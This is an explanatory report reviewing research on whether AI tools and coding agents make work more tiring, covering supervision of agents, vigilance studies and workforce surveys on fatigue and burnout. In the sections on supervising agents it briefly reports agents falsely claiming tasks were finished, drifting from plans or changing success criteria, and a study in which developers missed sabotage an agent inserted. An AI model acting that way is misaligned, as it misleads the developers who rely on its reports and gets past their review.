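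Management researchers spent decades trying to remove dull work. Elsbach and Hargadon describe the job characteristics model of the 1970s, which aimed to make factory jobs more motivating by adding variety, autonomy, feedback and a sense that the work mattered. They do not reject the model, but they think employers took it too far with professionals who were already short of time, and they recommend only small doses of easy work. They also cite Robert Karasek's theory of "active jobs", which, like the job demands-resources model, emphasizes the value of control. They note that a few empirical studies support Karasek's theory.

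The effort-recovery model also allows for this. Meijman and Mulder wrote that meeting demands always takes effort, but that it can also build skills and bring satisfaction. *Show what you know and deal with stress yourself* applies a version of the model to medical interns, in which stress comes from an imbalance between demands, control and what the person is able and willing to do. Ten disputed claims a day might therefore suit an experienced handler but overwhelm a trainee.

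AI can also make hard tasks less tiring. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* reports an experiment in which mental effort fell over a series of six tasks for people using the company's Copilot assistant, and rose for people without it. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and the experiment studied help with a set of tasks, not a day without easy tasks.

No published study appears to have measured the same workers' fatigue before and after AI took over their routine tasks. The nearest evidence is a survey, described in ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, in which replacing routine work was associated with lower burnout but not necessarily with less mental fatigue. Researchers could test the question directly by giving an AI agent to half of a claims team and asking everyone how tired they felt, several times a day, for some weeks before and after. They would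 also need to record what each handler did with the freed hours, to tell whether any rise in fatigue came from losing the easy tasks or from managers assigning more hard ones.

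## What makes supervising AI agents tiring?

Supervising agents can tire people even if their remaining tasks are no harder than before. A supervisor has to state exactly what they want, track work they don't see, understand results they did not produce, and decide when they have checked enough. Nearly all the evidence comes from software developers. Most say agents have made their work lighter, but many of those same developers find supervision very demanding.

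### A coding task from instruction to acceptance

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on short tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw how they work. The researchers used these observations and drawings to derive seven stages: planning, monitoring the agent, waiting for it, reviewing the result, correcting the agent with new instructions, fixing things by hand, and updating the standing notes that the agent reads before its next task. Developers often repeated the review and correction stages several times.

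The mental work starts with writing the instruction. "Let customers change their address" doesn't specify what happens if the parcel has already left, or if postage to the new address costs more. A developer who writes the code can settle such questions as they come up, but one who delegates has to anticipate them or find out later what the agent assumed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers often could not tell in advance how much detail an agent would need. One felt obliged to specify the programming language even when it was obvious. Another compared a good prompt to a story whose parts have to fit together, and said that writing one in the seconds people usually give it is "not an easy task for a human".

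Once the agent starts, it may drift from the plan. It might rewrite the whole checkout page when asked for an address form. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads, where developers described agents that changed the success criteria midway or added work nobody had requested. A developer can follow the agent's actions and stop it early, or let it finish and then deal with the damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most of their interviewees rarely watched an agent live, possibly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. One developer in Park and colleagues' study did other work or watched YouTube while the agent worked.

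Many developers start another agent while they wait for the first. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several agents in parallel, most commonly three. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. Each time developers switch to another agent, they have to recall what it is supposed to do, what it has already tried and why it has stopped. One person returned to the first window and could no longer remember or find what they had told the agent there. Another said that the brain gets "fried quickly" when several features are under way.

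A third person recalled an old joke among programmers that they can slack off while their code compiles. With five or six agents running, this person was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent. According to the recovery theory, this is a loss, because compiling used to give developers short breaks they did not have to ask for.

When the agent reports that the address form is finished, the developer has to work out what it did and why, most of which they would already know if they had written the code themselves. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees spent a long time working out the agent's code just to change something as small as a font size. Another said reading the agent's code was like reading someone else's handwriting. There is also a lot to read. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a concentrating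 person reads 20 to 40. If the developer asks for a correction, they may have to read everything again, because the agent could have changed other parts too.

The developer has no clear point at which to stop checking. The form may pass every test and still fail for an order that ships in two parcels. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, or assume that the agent did what its plan described. These shortcuts make the job bearable but let some errors through. The developer will be held responsible for those errors, and so may keep worrying about the work after accepting it.

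### Why watching is work

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that monitoring is demanding, although it looks restful and psychologists used to regard it as undemanding. Vigilance is the ability to monitor something for a long time and notice rare but critical events. Its study goes back to 1943, when the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They detected far fewer after the first half hour, and the decline then continued more slowly.

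The older explanation was that too little stimulation made people drowsy. Warm and colleagues argued that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, and drew on four kinds of evidence:

- Experiments compared tasks in which watchers must hold a standard in memory with tasks in which everything they need is on the display. The results fitted the idea of limited attention.
- People who did vigilance tasks rated the workload as high, and rated it higher when the task required more processing.
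- Ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain showed changes that accompanied the drop in performance.
- Questionnaires and bodily measures showed that people became less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task was difficult.

*Neuroergonomics*, a review of brain measurements at work, reports that the blood-flow change appears only when people are actively engaged in the task, which counts against simple drowsiness as the cause. The task doesn't have to be complicated. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, a study of why vigilance declines, attributes the difficulty to keeping one's attention on something monotonous.

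Psychologists still disagree about why performance falls. One theory Hemmerich and colleagues describe is that people get bored and their minds wander; another is that they can still see a target but become more reluctant to report it. One critic attributes the decline largely to laboratories forcing people to keep watching. Performance did not decline in a study of people looking for cancer in mammograms, where mistakes are serious. Rest periods and control over the pace also help, and most developers have more of both than radar operators do.

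The research therefore applies to only part of a developer's supervision. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which is like driving on an empty motorway, from the more intense attention needed in city traffic at rush hour. Supervising four agents that keep asking questions is more like driving at rush hour. Reviewing a long series of permission requests that are nearly always harmless, or looking for one mistake in several hundred lines of plausible code, is more like driving on the empty motorway. When reading the code, the developer also has to compare each line with a remembered intention, as in some of the laboratory tasks.

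### What 203 developers reported

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of how developers experience this work. Over five weeks in August and September 2026, the researchers recruited current users of coding agents through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research.

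The researchers received 583 survey submissions and kept 203. They rejected 122 as incomplete, duplicated, inattentive or otherwise invalid. They rejected another 251 from the social media group because respondents had finished in under 13 minutes a questionnaire meant to take 20 to 30, and removed seven more after reading them individually. Of the remaining developers, 124 came through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific. About 64% lived in the United States, and half used agents every day.

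These developers were mostly positive about agents. Among them, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 72% said agents had reduced the mental effort their tasks required, and 72% found coding more enjoyable.

Wu and colleagues also asked how mentally demanding ten supervision activities were, and 63% of the developers rated at least five of them as "very" or "extremely" demanding. The activities that most often received these ratings were:

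- making sense of code that someone or something else had produced, and reviewing it (59%)
- keeping up with what had changed in different files, sessions or agents (58%)
- not knowing for certain whether the output was right and nothing was missing (57%).

Half of the sample, 101 people, reported a lighter workload and also rated at least five activities this highly. About 60% of those with a lighter workload gave such ratings, slightly below the 63% for the whole sample, so a lighter workload did not mean easy supervision. Both answers can be true because total effort can fall even as each hour becomes more demanding.

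Wu and colleagues report that the more demanding developers found it to monitor agents while doing other tasks, the more they agreed that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (Spearman's ρ = 0.34). These developers were also more likely to say that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (ρ = 0.37). Spearman's ρ is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Both correlations are moderate, and squaring them suggests that one ranking accounts for about 12% to 14% of the variation in the other.

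The researchers tested 198 such pairs, relating supervision demands and agent problems to statements about work. After they corrected for the number of tests, 90 remained significant. Most links involved lower satisfaction, self-doubt, worry about jobs or pressure to keep up with others, and very few involved enjoyment. About a quarter of respondents agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that they made the work less satisfying.

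None of this shows that supervision causes the dissatisfaction. Everyone answered only once, so developers who already disliked the job may have found monitoring more of a burden, or a tight deadline may have made both worse. The correlations could also come from people who agree with most statements they are shown, although Wu and colleagues think this less likely because some of the correlations were negative. The sample was not random, and it left out anyone who had given up on agents, including any who did so because supervising them was exhausting.

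The ratings also have no baseline, which is a bigger gap for the question of exhaustion. Developers rated how demanding supervision was, but not how tired they were at the end of the day or how demanding it had been to write the code themselves. Reviewing a colleague's code was already hard before AI.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of technical staff at JetBrains. Among those who used coding agents, 51% said the agents lowered their cognitive load, while 31% said the agents raised it. Saving time did not seem to protect people, since the load they reported was almost unrelated to the hours they saved (a correlation of 0.11). "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired," one respondent wrote. These answers were self-reports from a single point in time, at a company that sells AI coding tools.

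### Who found it tiring, and who did not

Interviews and written answers help explain these ratings. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) collected written accounts of technostress, the strain of using and adapting to new technology, from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. The table compares this study with the three used in the walk-through above.

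| Study | People | What they found hard | Signs of little strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 developers, interviewed in 2025 | Specifying intent, reading unfamiliar code, reviewing again after each fix | One let agents "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter |
| Long and colleagues | 14 regular users of parallel agents | Remembering each session, noticing when an agent was stuck | None free of the effort, but one called it only "a little more tiring" |
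| Park and colleagues | 19 developers observed, plus Reddit threads | Keeping agents to the plan, enforcing quality, understanding the code | Some did something else while the agent worked |
| de Souza Santos and colleagues | 121 software professionals | Checking and correcting output, understanding and controlling code | 13 reported no difficult experience |

Understanding code one did not write comes up in three of these studies and was also the most demanding activity in Wu and colleagues' survey. Long and colleagues heard more about memory and switching, as expected, since they had chosen people experienced with parallel agents. In a second group of 16 developers, most of them newer to parallel work, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions.

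The technostress study comes closest to describing exhaustion. De Souza Santos and colleagues sorted the answers into overlapping themes. Sixty-three people mentioned software that was harder to understand, control and maintain, and 59 mentioned extra or more intense work. Twenty-nine answers fell under strain and constraint, a theme that included fatigue and anxiety but also the effort of learning new tools every week. One respondent in this group found reviewing and debugging AI-generated code often "more mentally exhausting than writing it from scratch".

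The researchers asked for experiences, "if any", that made the job harder or more stressful. Because this question encourages complaints, the counts provide little evidence of how common strain is. For the same reason, the answers from the 13 people who reported no such experience are more informative. One of them said that AI had made the work much easier.

*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) usefully distinguishes the effort of checking whether AI output is good from the strain of choosing among many plausible suggestions. If an agent offers three sound ways to store the new address, the developer still has to pick one. The column draws on only eight sources, seven of them by practitioners, so it adds little evidence of how often this happens.

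The programmer Simon Willison writes in a blog post, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), that he often has two or three projects running in parallel and gets a lot done, but feels almost drained of mental energy after an hour or two. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, he describes running four agents on four different problems and being "wiped out for the day" by about 11 in the morning. He adds that using agents well takes "every inch of my 25 years of experience".

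Willison still doesn't find supervising agents easy despite his experience, perhaps because that experience lets him take on four problems at once. But his account can't show whether the difficulty of the problems or switching between them tires him. To find out, he would have to spend some mornings on one hard problem with one agent, and others on four easy problems with four agents.

### Would better agents make it less tiring?

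Much of this strain might come from immature tools. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 37% often had to restart sessions that had become too long or confused. When JetBrains staff described what cost them time, 49% of the answers mentioned wrong or poor output and 24% mentioned problems such as setup and outages. Better agents and software could reduce all of these problems.

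Long and colleagues tested part of this idea by building a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a record of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. The 16 developers in the second group each worked on two small projects for 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without. With the tool, they completed an average of 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2, switched context less and said that keeping track of agents took less effort.

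However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment also left out code review, which developers elsewhere named as one of the hardest parts. People also ran more agents with the tool, about 3.3 at the busiest moment instead of 2.3. Afterwards they thought they could comfortably supervise four with the tool and two or three without it. If that happened at work, some of the effort saved on each agent would go into supervising another one.

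Waiting for better agents may not make supervision easier, because rarer errors are harder to catch. Wu and colleagues take this argument from Bainbridge, who observed that people get less practice at handling failures as a system fails less often. Another reason comes from one of the vigilance theories that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, in which people put less effort into watching as they get used to how rarely a target appears.

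Developers already skip some checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed the code, though deliberate sabotage is presumably harder to spot than an ordinary mistake.

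Whether greater reliability makes supervision less tiring probably depends on whether it lets people stop checking. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, *C* the time that error would cost later, and *k* the time a check takes. If a check finds every error, it saves time on average when

*p* × *C* > *k*

Suppose checking an agent's change takes a developer 10 minutes, and an error in a shop's address form would take five hours to fix. If 10% of changes contain an error, skipping the check adds an average of 30 minutes of repair work, so checking is worthwhile. At 1%, it adds only three minutes, and the developer can reasonably stop checking and do something else. But if the agent is working on the payment system, where an error might take 100 hours to fix, skipping the check still adds an average of an hour at the 1% rate. The developer then has to keep reading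 every change as carefully as before, even though only one in a hundred contains an error.

These figures are invented, and real checks miss things, but the example suggests that more reliable agents would relieve people whose mistakes have minor consequences well before those whose mistakes have serious ones. Making errors easier to undo would help the second group too, because it lowers *C*. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, developers asked for reliability in 66% of the answers and for ways to limit or reverse the damage in 19%.

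## What do large surveys find about fatigue, burnout and job satisfaction?

Large surveys that measure workers' AI use and wellbeing separately usually find little connection between the two. However, a minority of AI users report mental fatigue, and people whose AI needs close supervision report more of it. When pollsters ask workers directly whether AI has added to their workload or stress, often half or more say yes.

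### The "brain fry" study

The best-known figures on AI and fatigue come from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, a March 2026 Harvard Business Review article by Julie Bedard and colleagues. The researchers, from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies.

Workers who said their AI tools needed a high degree of direct monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (the feeling of having too much information to process) than workers who said their tools needed little. Fatigue was also higher among people who said AI had increased their workload.

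High oversight in this study may not mean supervising agents. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *'AI brain fry' is real* that reading and interpreting a language model's text takes a lot of oversight, while leaving administrative tasks to an agent takes less.

The researchers asked about "brain fry" last. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), they asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" that went beyond their cognitive capacity. Among those who used AI, 14% said yes. The share was lowest in legal roles, at 6%, and highest in marketing, at 26%, followed by human resources, operations, engineering, finance and IT. People described a mental fog or a buzzing feeling, slow decisions and headaches. One finance director had gone back and forth with AI until they could no longer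 tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

People who reported brain fry had 33% more decision fatigue than those who did not. They scored 11% higher on a measure of how often they made minor mistakes, such as formatting errors, and 39% higher on a measure of major mistakes, such as those that could affect safety. Among them, 34% actively intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others.

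Burnout scores were 15% lower among workers who used AI to substantially cut the time they spent on routine or repetitive tasks than among workers who did not. These workers also felt more engaged and closer to their colleagues, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Bedard and colleagues think burnout and fatigue differed because burnout questionnaires mostly measure physical and emotional distress, while closely supervising AI overtaxes attention and working memory.

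This finding counts against the simplest version of the idea that routine tasks give people a rest. If losing easy work wore people out, those who had handed much of it to AI should have been more fatigued than everyone else, but the article reports no such difference. The finding is not conclusive, because some people may have lost tedious work and others restful work, and the two effects could cancel out.

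Fatigue also varied with how managers and employers behaved, in some cases by more than it varied with oversight:

| Workers who reported | Mental fatigue score, compared with other workers |
|---|---|
| AI that needs a high rather than a low degree of oversight | 12% higher |
| An employer that expects more work because of AI | 12% higher |
| A manager who leaves staff to work out AI for themselves | 5% higher |
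| A manager who answers questions about AI | 15% lower |
| An employer that values work-life balance | 28% lower |

Fatigue was higher among people who felt pressure from their team to use AI, and lower where the team had made AI part of how it worked together. But an employer that values work-life balance probably also sets lighter workloads, so its staff might be less tired whether or not they used AI.

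### What the percentages mean

"12% more mental fatigue" is a difference between average scores on a questionnaire, not in the number of people who were tired. The percentage depends on how the researchers number the answers. If the answers run from 1 to 5 and two groups average 2.5 and 2.8, the second group scores 12% higher. If the same answers are numbered from 0 to 4, the averages become 1.5 and 1.8, and the second group scores 20% higher.

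Dividing the difference by the spread of the scores, as the studies of short breaks did, would avoid this problem. The article gives neither the spread nor the length of the scales. The 39% figure for major mistakes could be especially misleading, because a small difference in scores becomes a large percentage if most people hardly ever make such mistakes.

The 14% figure has other problems. Respondents were asked whether they had *ever* had this kind of fatigue, so one bad afternoon counts as much as a year of them. The question also named AI as the cause, and someone with a headache after a long day of AI and deadlines might not otherwise have blamed AI. Asking this question last kept it from influencing the earlier answers, but its wording could still influence the answers to the question itself. But words such as "excessive" may have led some tired people to say no, so the true share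 could be higher or lower.

The figures for individual roles are even less certain. If the survey had about 100 AI users in each role, the 95% margin of error would be about nine percentage points for marketing and five for legal work. The gap between those two would probably appear again if the survey were repeated, but the order of the roles in between might change.

Respondents answered only once and reported on themselves, as in Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, so their answers cannot show what caused what. Brain fry may cause mistakes, or people who have just made a serious mistake may start checking everything and tire themselves out.

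Bedard and colleagues also found that self-reported productivity rose as people went from one AI tool to three, then dipped. They therefore advise employers to limit the number of agents each person oversees. But the number of tools a person uses can differ from the number of agents they oversee. A developer can run five agents inside a single tool, and a marketer can use four tools with no agents.

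BCG sells advice on adopting AI. The remedies in the article, such as redesigning work and communicating a clear AI strategy, are services that consultancies offer, although the finding that AI tires some of its users is not an obvious sales pitch.

### BCG's survey of 11,749 workers

In a second survey, BCG asked more directly about remaining tasks. *AI at Work*, published in June 2026, covers 11,749 employees, managers and leaders in 14 markets. Of these, 67% agreed that AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work, and 17% disagreed.

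No other large survey measures support for the popular claim as directly, and two-thirds of respondents agreed with it. But the statement has two parts, and some workers could agree with only the first. An example is a claims handler whose agent settles the simple cases and who now spends the saved time in meetings. More than half of the frontline employees who regularly used AI also said they did not spend the time they saved on more strategic work. Complex work need not be strategic, but this suggests that harder tasks do not automatically fill the time that AI frees.

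Among the 9,923 regular AI users, 67% said their job satisfaction had risen since they adopted AI, and 41% said their cognitive load had risen too. BCG calls this a "joy paradox", in which AI makes work better and harder at once. But as few as 8% of regular users could have reported both, since the two shares add up to 108%.

It is also unclear whether a higher cognitive load is bad. BCG (2026) describes the 41% as reporting increased "mental strain" in its web summary and slides, but the underlying chart shows a change in cognitive load, and people may enjoy having to think harder. Among people who had used AI regularly for less than six months, those who reported cognitive load were 43 percentage points more likely to enjoy their work than those who did not. Among those with more than a year's experience, the gap was 21 points. If respondents had understood "cognitive load" as exhaustion,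 one would expect those who reported it to be less likely to enjoy their work.

David Martin of BCG told Channel Dive that people who use AI do less menial work and spend more of their day on mentally demanding problems. Martin finds that this can be enjoyable, but that evaluating agents' work takes time and effort.

Leaders made up about a third of the sample, far more than in most workplaces, and their answers differed from everyone else's:

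| Regular AI users | Higher job satisfaction | Higher cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline employees | 57% | 37% |
| Managers | 65% | 37% |
| Leaders | 77% | 48% |

The row for frontline employees, meaning white-collar staff who don't manage anyone, therefore describes most office workers better than the headline figures do, and its figures are less extreme in both respects.

BCG's press release also says that 47% of respondents spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. The slides report only that 47% agreed their role had shifted towards managing and directing AI. Someone who has gone from no time with AI to an hour a day could agree with that and still do the work themselves for the other seven. Separately, 52% said AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting its output. Only 30% said their organisation had integrated agents into its workflows,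 so much of this reviewing probably involved chatbots and other assistants.

### When researchers measure AI use and wellbeing separately

When a survey asks people how AI has changed their satisfaction or stress, they have to judge cause and effect themselves. Academic researchers more often ask about AI and wellbeing in separate questions, or estimate how much AI could affect an occupation, and then look for a relationship with wellbeing.

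*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) uses German household data that predate generative AI to compare changes over time in occupations with high and low AI exposure. If average life satisfaction fell from 7.4 to 7.3 in exposed occupations and from 7.2 to 7.1 in the others, for example, the method would attribute none of the fall to AI, because satisfaction fell equally in both groups. Wellbeing in the two groups had followed similar trends before AI became widely available, which makes the comparison more credible.

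The study found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health. If anything, workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding. That explanation would limit the study's relevance to today's argument, since a claims handler who supervises an agent was not doing heavy physical work before.

Exposure scores also don't measure whether an individual uses AI, so two lawyers have the same score even if one uses it all day and the other has never opened it. Khan, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* that the German workers who used AI tools themselves reported somewhat lower satisfaction with their lives and jobs.

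A newer Finnish study, *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion* (Savolainen, Osma and colleagues, 2026), measured actual AI use among 2,109 employed adults, who were surveyed in autumn 2024 and followed up twice at half-yearly intervals. It measured exhaustion with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire, and separated differences between people from changes within one person. Without that separation, AI could look harmful in a single survey because a naturally anxious person might both use it more and feel more exhausted.

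In Wu and colleagues' developer survey, exhaustion was related to a tendency to compare oneself with others, but not to frequent AI use at work. The survey also linked demanding supervision to unfavourable comparisons with other people. Perhaps seeing a colleague get ahead with AI tires people more than using it themselves.

The most recent national evidence comes from a March 2026 survey by the US Census Bureau. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,238 employed adults from the survey, who said which of 11 kinds of task they had used AI for. Moderate to severe psychological distress was about as common among AI users (7.7%) as among other workers (7.3%).

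People who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with their lives. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of kinds of task was associated with an increase of 0.11 standard deviations in satisfaction, which would account for roughly 1% of the variation between people. AI users also tended to be richer, with about 42% living in households with incomes of at least $150,000, compared with 17% of other workers. The researchers adjusted for income, education and occupation, but such adjustments rarely capture every advantage.

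The same increase in AI use was associated with a 13% higher prevalence of loneliness. This association appeared only after the researchers adjusted for income, education and region, so it is less secure than the life satisfaction result. It does fit one of their proposed explanations, that people who can ask an AI have less reason to consult a colleague.

This survey's four distress questions covered nervousness, uncontrollable worry, loss of interest and low mood, but not tiredness. A developer as exhausted as Willison could therefore truthfully report no distress.

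### AI as a manager, and AI as a threat

Some surveys use "AI exposure" to mean something quite different from a worker's own use of AI. Khan and colleagues analysed 8,065 employees in 27 European Union countries who had answered an official survey in spring 2024. They measured exposure as how often algorithms carried out management activities at the respondent's workplace.

People with more of this exposure had slightly lower wellbeing (a standardised coefficient of −0.073, where 0 means no relationship). People whose employers provided digital tools or training had higher wellbeing, and this relationship was almost three times as strong (0.209). But the wellbeing measure combined satisfaction with life and the ability to pay one's bills, so these results are weak evidence about fatigue and no evidence about supervising agents.

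Worry about AI seems to matter more for exhaustion than how often people use it. *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment*, a study of Chinese doctors, found no significant relationship between how often they used generative AI and how exhausted they were. Doctors who saw more risk in AI reported more exhaustion, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

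Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *The impact of generative AI use on employees’ psychological distress*, surveyed 424 Chinese employees and found that AI use was linked to distress through job insecurity and loneliness. Employees who used AI more felt lonelier and less secure in their jobs, and those who felt that way were more distressed. Neither feeling depends on the remaining tasks being hard, so a worker could be distressed about AI even if it had barely changed their daily tasks.

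Workers may also use some of the time AI saves to recover. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), based on a representative survey of Korean workers, reports almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved with AI and changes in their output. The saved time went mainly into leisure at work and other tasks. According to the paper, workers may also benefit less if AI takes over fulfilling work, because they spend more time on less fulfilling tasks. Job satisfaction may depend as much on which tasks people lose as on how hard the remaining ones are.

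### Polls of professionals in late 2026

Polls from the second half of 2026 give a gloomier picture. Most come from companies and campaign groups with an interest in the subject:

- The consultancy Korn Ferry (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 professionals in 11 markets for its annual workforce report.
- The polling company YouGov questioned 4,126 scientists, engineers and other technical staff in five countries for a recruitment firm, which published the results as SThree's *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"* (2026).
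- The technology conference Web Summit surveyed people in the industry, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds*.
- The IT services company Ensono surveyed 1,500 women in technology in the US, the UK and India, according to Tech Times UK's *The Hidden Cost of AI?* (2026).
- TechEquity, an advocacy group in Oakland, surveyed 373 employed and unemployed US tech workers, according to KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says*.
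- A newsletter for people who build technology products ran its second yearly survey of tech workers, which Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, describe.

| Source | Share | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Times UK | 87% | Burnout |
| KQED | 78% | AI has increased stress at work |
| Constantin | 59% | AI has increased their workload |
| Segal and Rachitsky | 56% | Significant burnout |
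| Korn Ferry | 52% | AI has increased their workload |
| SThree | 13% | Colleagues left for AI-related reasons linked to unsustainable workloads |

Ensono's 87% covers burnout from any cause, including causes much older than AI, while BCG's 14% covers only fatigue that people blamed on AI, so the two figures are compatible. Some women in the Ensono survey also said AI had made their workload more manageable.

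Small differences in wording can also change what a survey finding means. According to Korn Ferry's press release, 52% of workers find that AI has increased their workloads. *Is AI making employees' workloads heavier?* (Human Resources Director, 2026) instead reports that the same 52% say AI tools have increased the number of tasks expected of them. Someone who does twice as many tasks, each in half the time, has more tasks but no more work. In the same survey, 63% said AI had made them more efficient.

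Korn Ferry also found that 55% of managers were exhausted, but 42% of organisations had cut management roles in the past year. The remaining managers may be tired because they are doing a former colleague's job, regardless of how AI affects their work.

SThree's figure counts people who saw colleagues leave. If one overworked engineer resigns from a team of twenty, the other nineteen can all truthfully report it, so the figure doesn't measure how many people left their jobs because of AI.

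The newsletter survey is more useful because it has results for two years. The share of respondents reporting significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7%, although different people may have answered each time. Nearly half (49%) said AI had "amplified" them as professionals, while 19% felt destabilised or diminished, and burnout was higher in the groups that felt worse about AI. More respondents worried about having to do more for the same pay (51%) than about losing their job to AI (22%). The quality of a person's manager was the strongest predictor of burnout, and management also seemed important in the BCG study.

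### Why the results differ

Surveys disagree largely because they ask about stress in different ways. Polls that ask people whether AI has increased their stress usually find that many say yes, while studies that measure AI use and stress separately usually find little or no relationship. People may be wrong about the cause of their stress, especially in a year of layoffs and constant news about AI. But they may also notice a change that comparing users with non-users would miss, for example if AI has raised the pace for everyone on a team, including those who never use it.

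The surveys also measure different conditions. Savolainen and colleagues measured exhaustion as a part of burnout, Bather and colleagues measured anxiety and low mood, and Bedard and colleagues measured mental fatigue separately from burnout. Judging by their results, a worker can be better off on one measure but not on another. A question about mental fatigue would not detect the loss of interest in work that one developer described in *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a survey of 442 developers about generative AI and burnout. The developer reported getting through a great deal of work with AI but added, "I am losing my passion for the work".

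Averages can also hide a badly affected minority. Suppose one AI user in seven becomes half a standard deviation more exhausted, a medium-sized effect, and the others do not change. The average for all users rises by only 0.07 standard deviations. A single survey of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users could distinguish a difference from chance only if it were at least about 0.09 standard deviations, so it would miss this effect about two times out of three. Such a survey could therefore find no relationship even if 14% of users had brain fry.

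The reassuring results of these surveys also apply mainly to people who use AI as an assistant. The German data predate chatbots, and the Finnish and European studies began in 2024, when few people used agents. Even in 2026, Bather and colleagues counted someone who had used AI once to look something up the same as someone who supervised several agents every day. Large surveys of the whole workforce still include few people who spend their day like the developers in the previous section.

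Finally, people partly choose how much AI they use. A claims handler who is already exhausted may turn to AI for help, which makes AI look tiring, while a colleague with a light workload may have the energy to experiment with it, which has the opposite effect. Following the same people over time controls for differences in personality but doesn't solve this problem, because a bad month can raise both AI use and exhaustion.

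Randomly assigning who gets the AI would solve this problem, but few researchers have done so. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, the systematic review mentioned earlier, covered 43 studies. Only three were randomised controlled studies, and 20 measured burnout or one of its established dimensions. The review also grouped assistants, systems that monitor or direct workers, and workers' perceptions of AI together as "AI exposure", so a count of the studies that found harm would mix very different experiences.

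## Does AI lead people to take on more work and longer hours?

AI users often take on extra tasks, and many put the time they save into other work. Whether they work longer hours is much less certain. One American study found longer hours in the occupations that AI could affect most, but Danish records show no change in hours among people who actually use chatbots. In a randomised experiment, office workers spent less time on email, including outside working hours.

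Workload can increase without the tasks getting harder. A claims handler who settles sixty simple claims a day instead of forty has more work, but the claims are no harder. An employer could cause this by raising targets, even if AI took over none of the easy tasks.

### How saving time can add work

Suppose AI cuts the time the handler needs for a letter from 30 minutes to 20. The handler saves time overall only if the number of letters grows by less than half. If *s* is the share of time saved on each task, total time stays the same when the number of tasks grows by

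*s* / (1 − *s*)

A tool that halves the time per task saves no time overall if the number of tasks doubles. Far fewer extra tasks are enough to cancel out a small saving. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) estimates that chatbots in Denmark save an average of 3% of work time, and about three extra tasks per hundred would cancel that out.

The number of tasks can grow for several reasons. Some tasks now take so little effort to start that the handler takes them on, such as rewriting the department's old template letters. The handler can also draft a clause that used to go to the legal team. After a few months the manager is used to sixty letters a day and plans staffing around that number. And if rival insurers speed up too, customers start to expect an answer the same day, so the benefit goes to them rather than to the handler.

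*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 prediction that more efficient engines would increase demand for coal by making coal more useful. Demand for people's work may likewise rise when each hour produces more.

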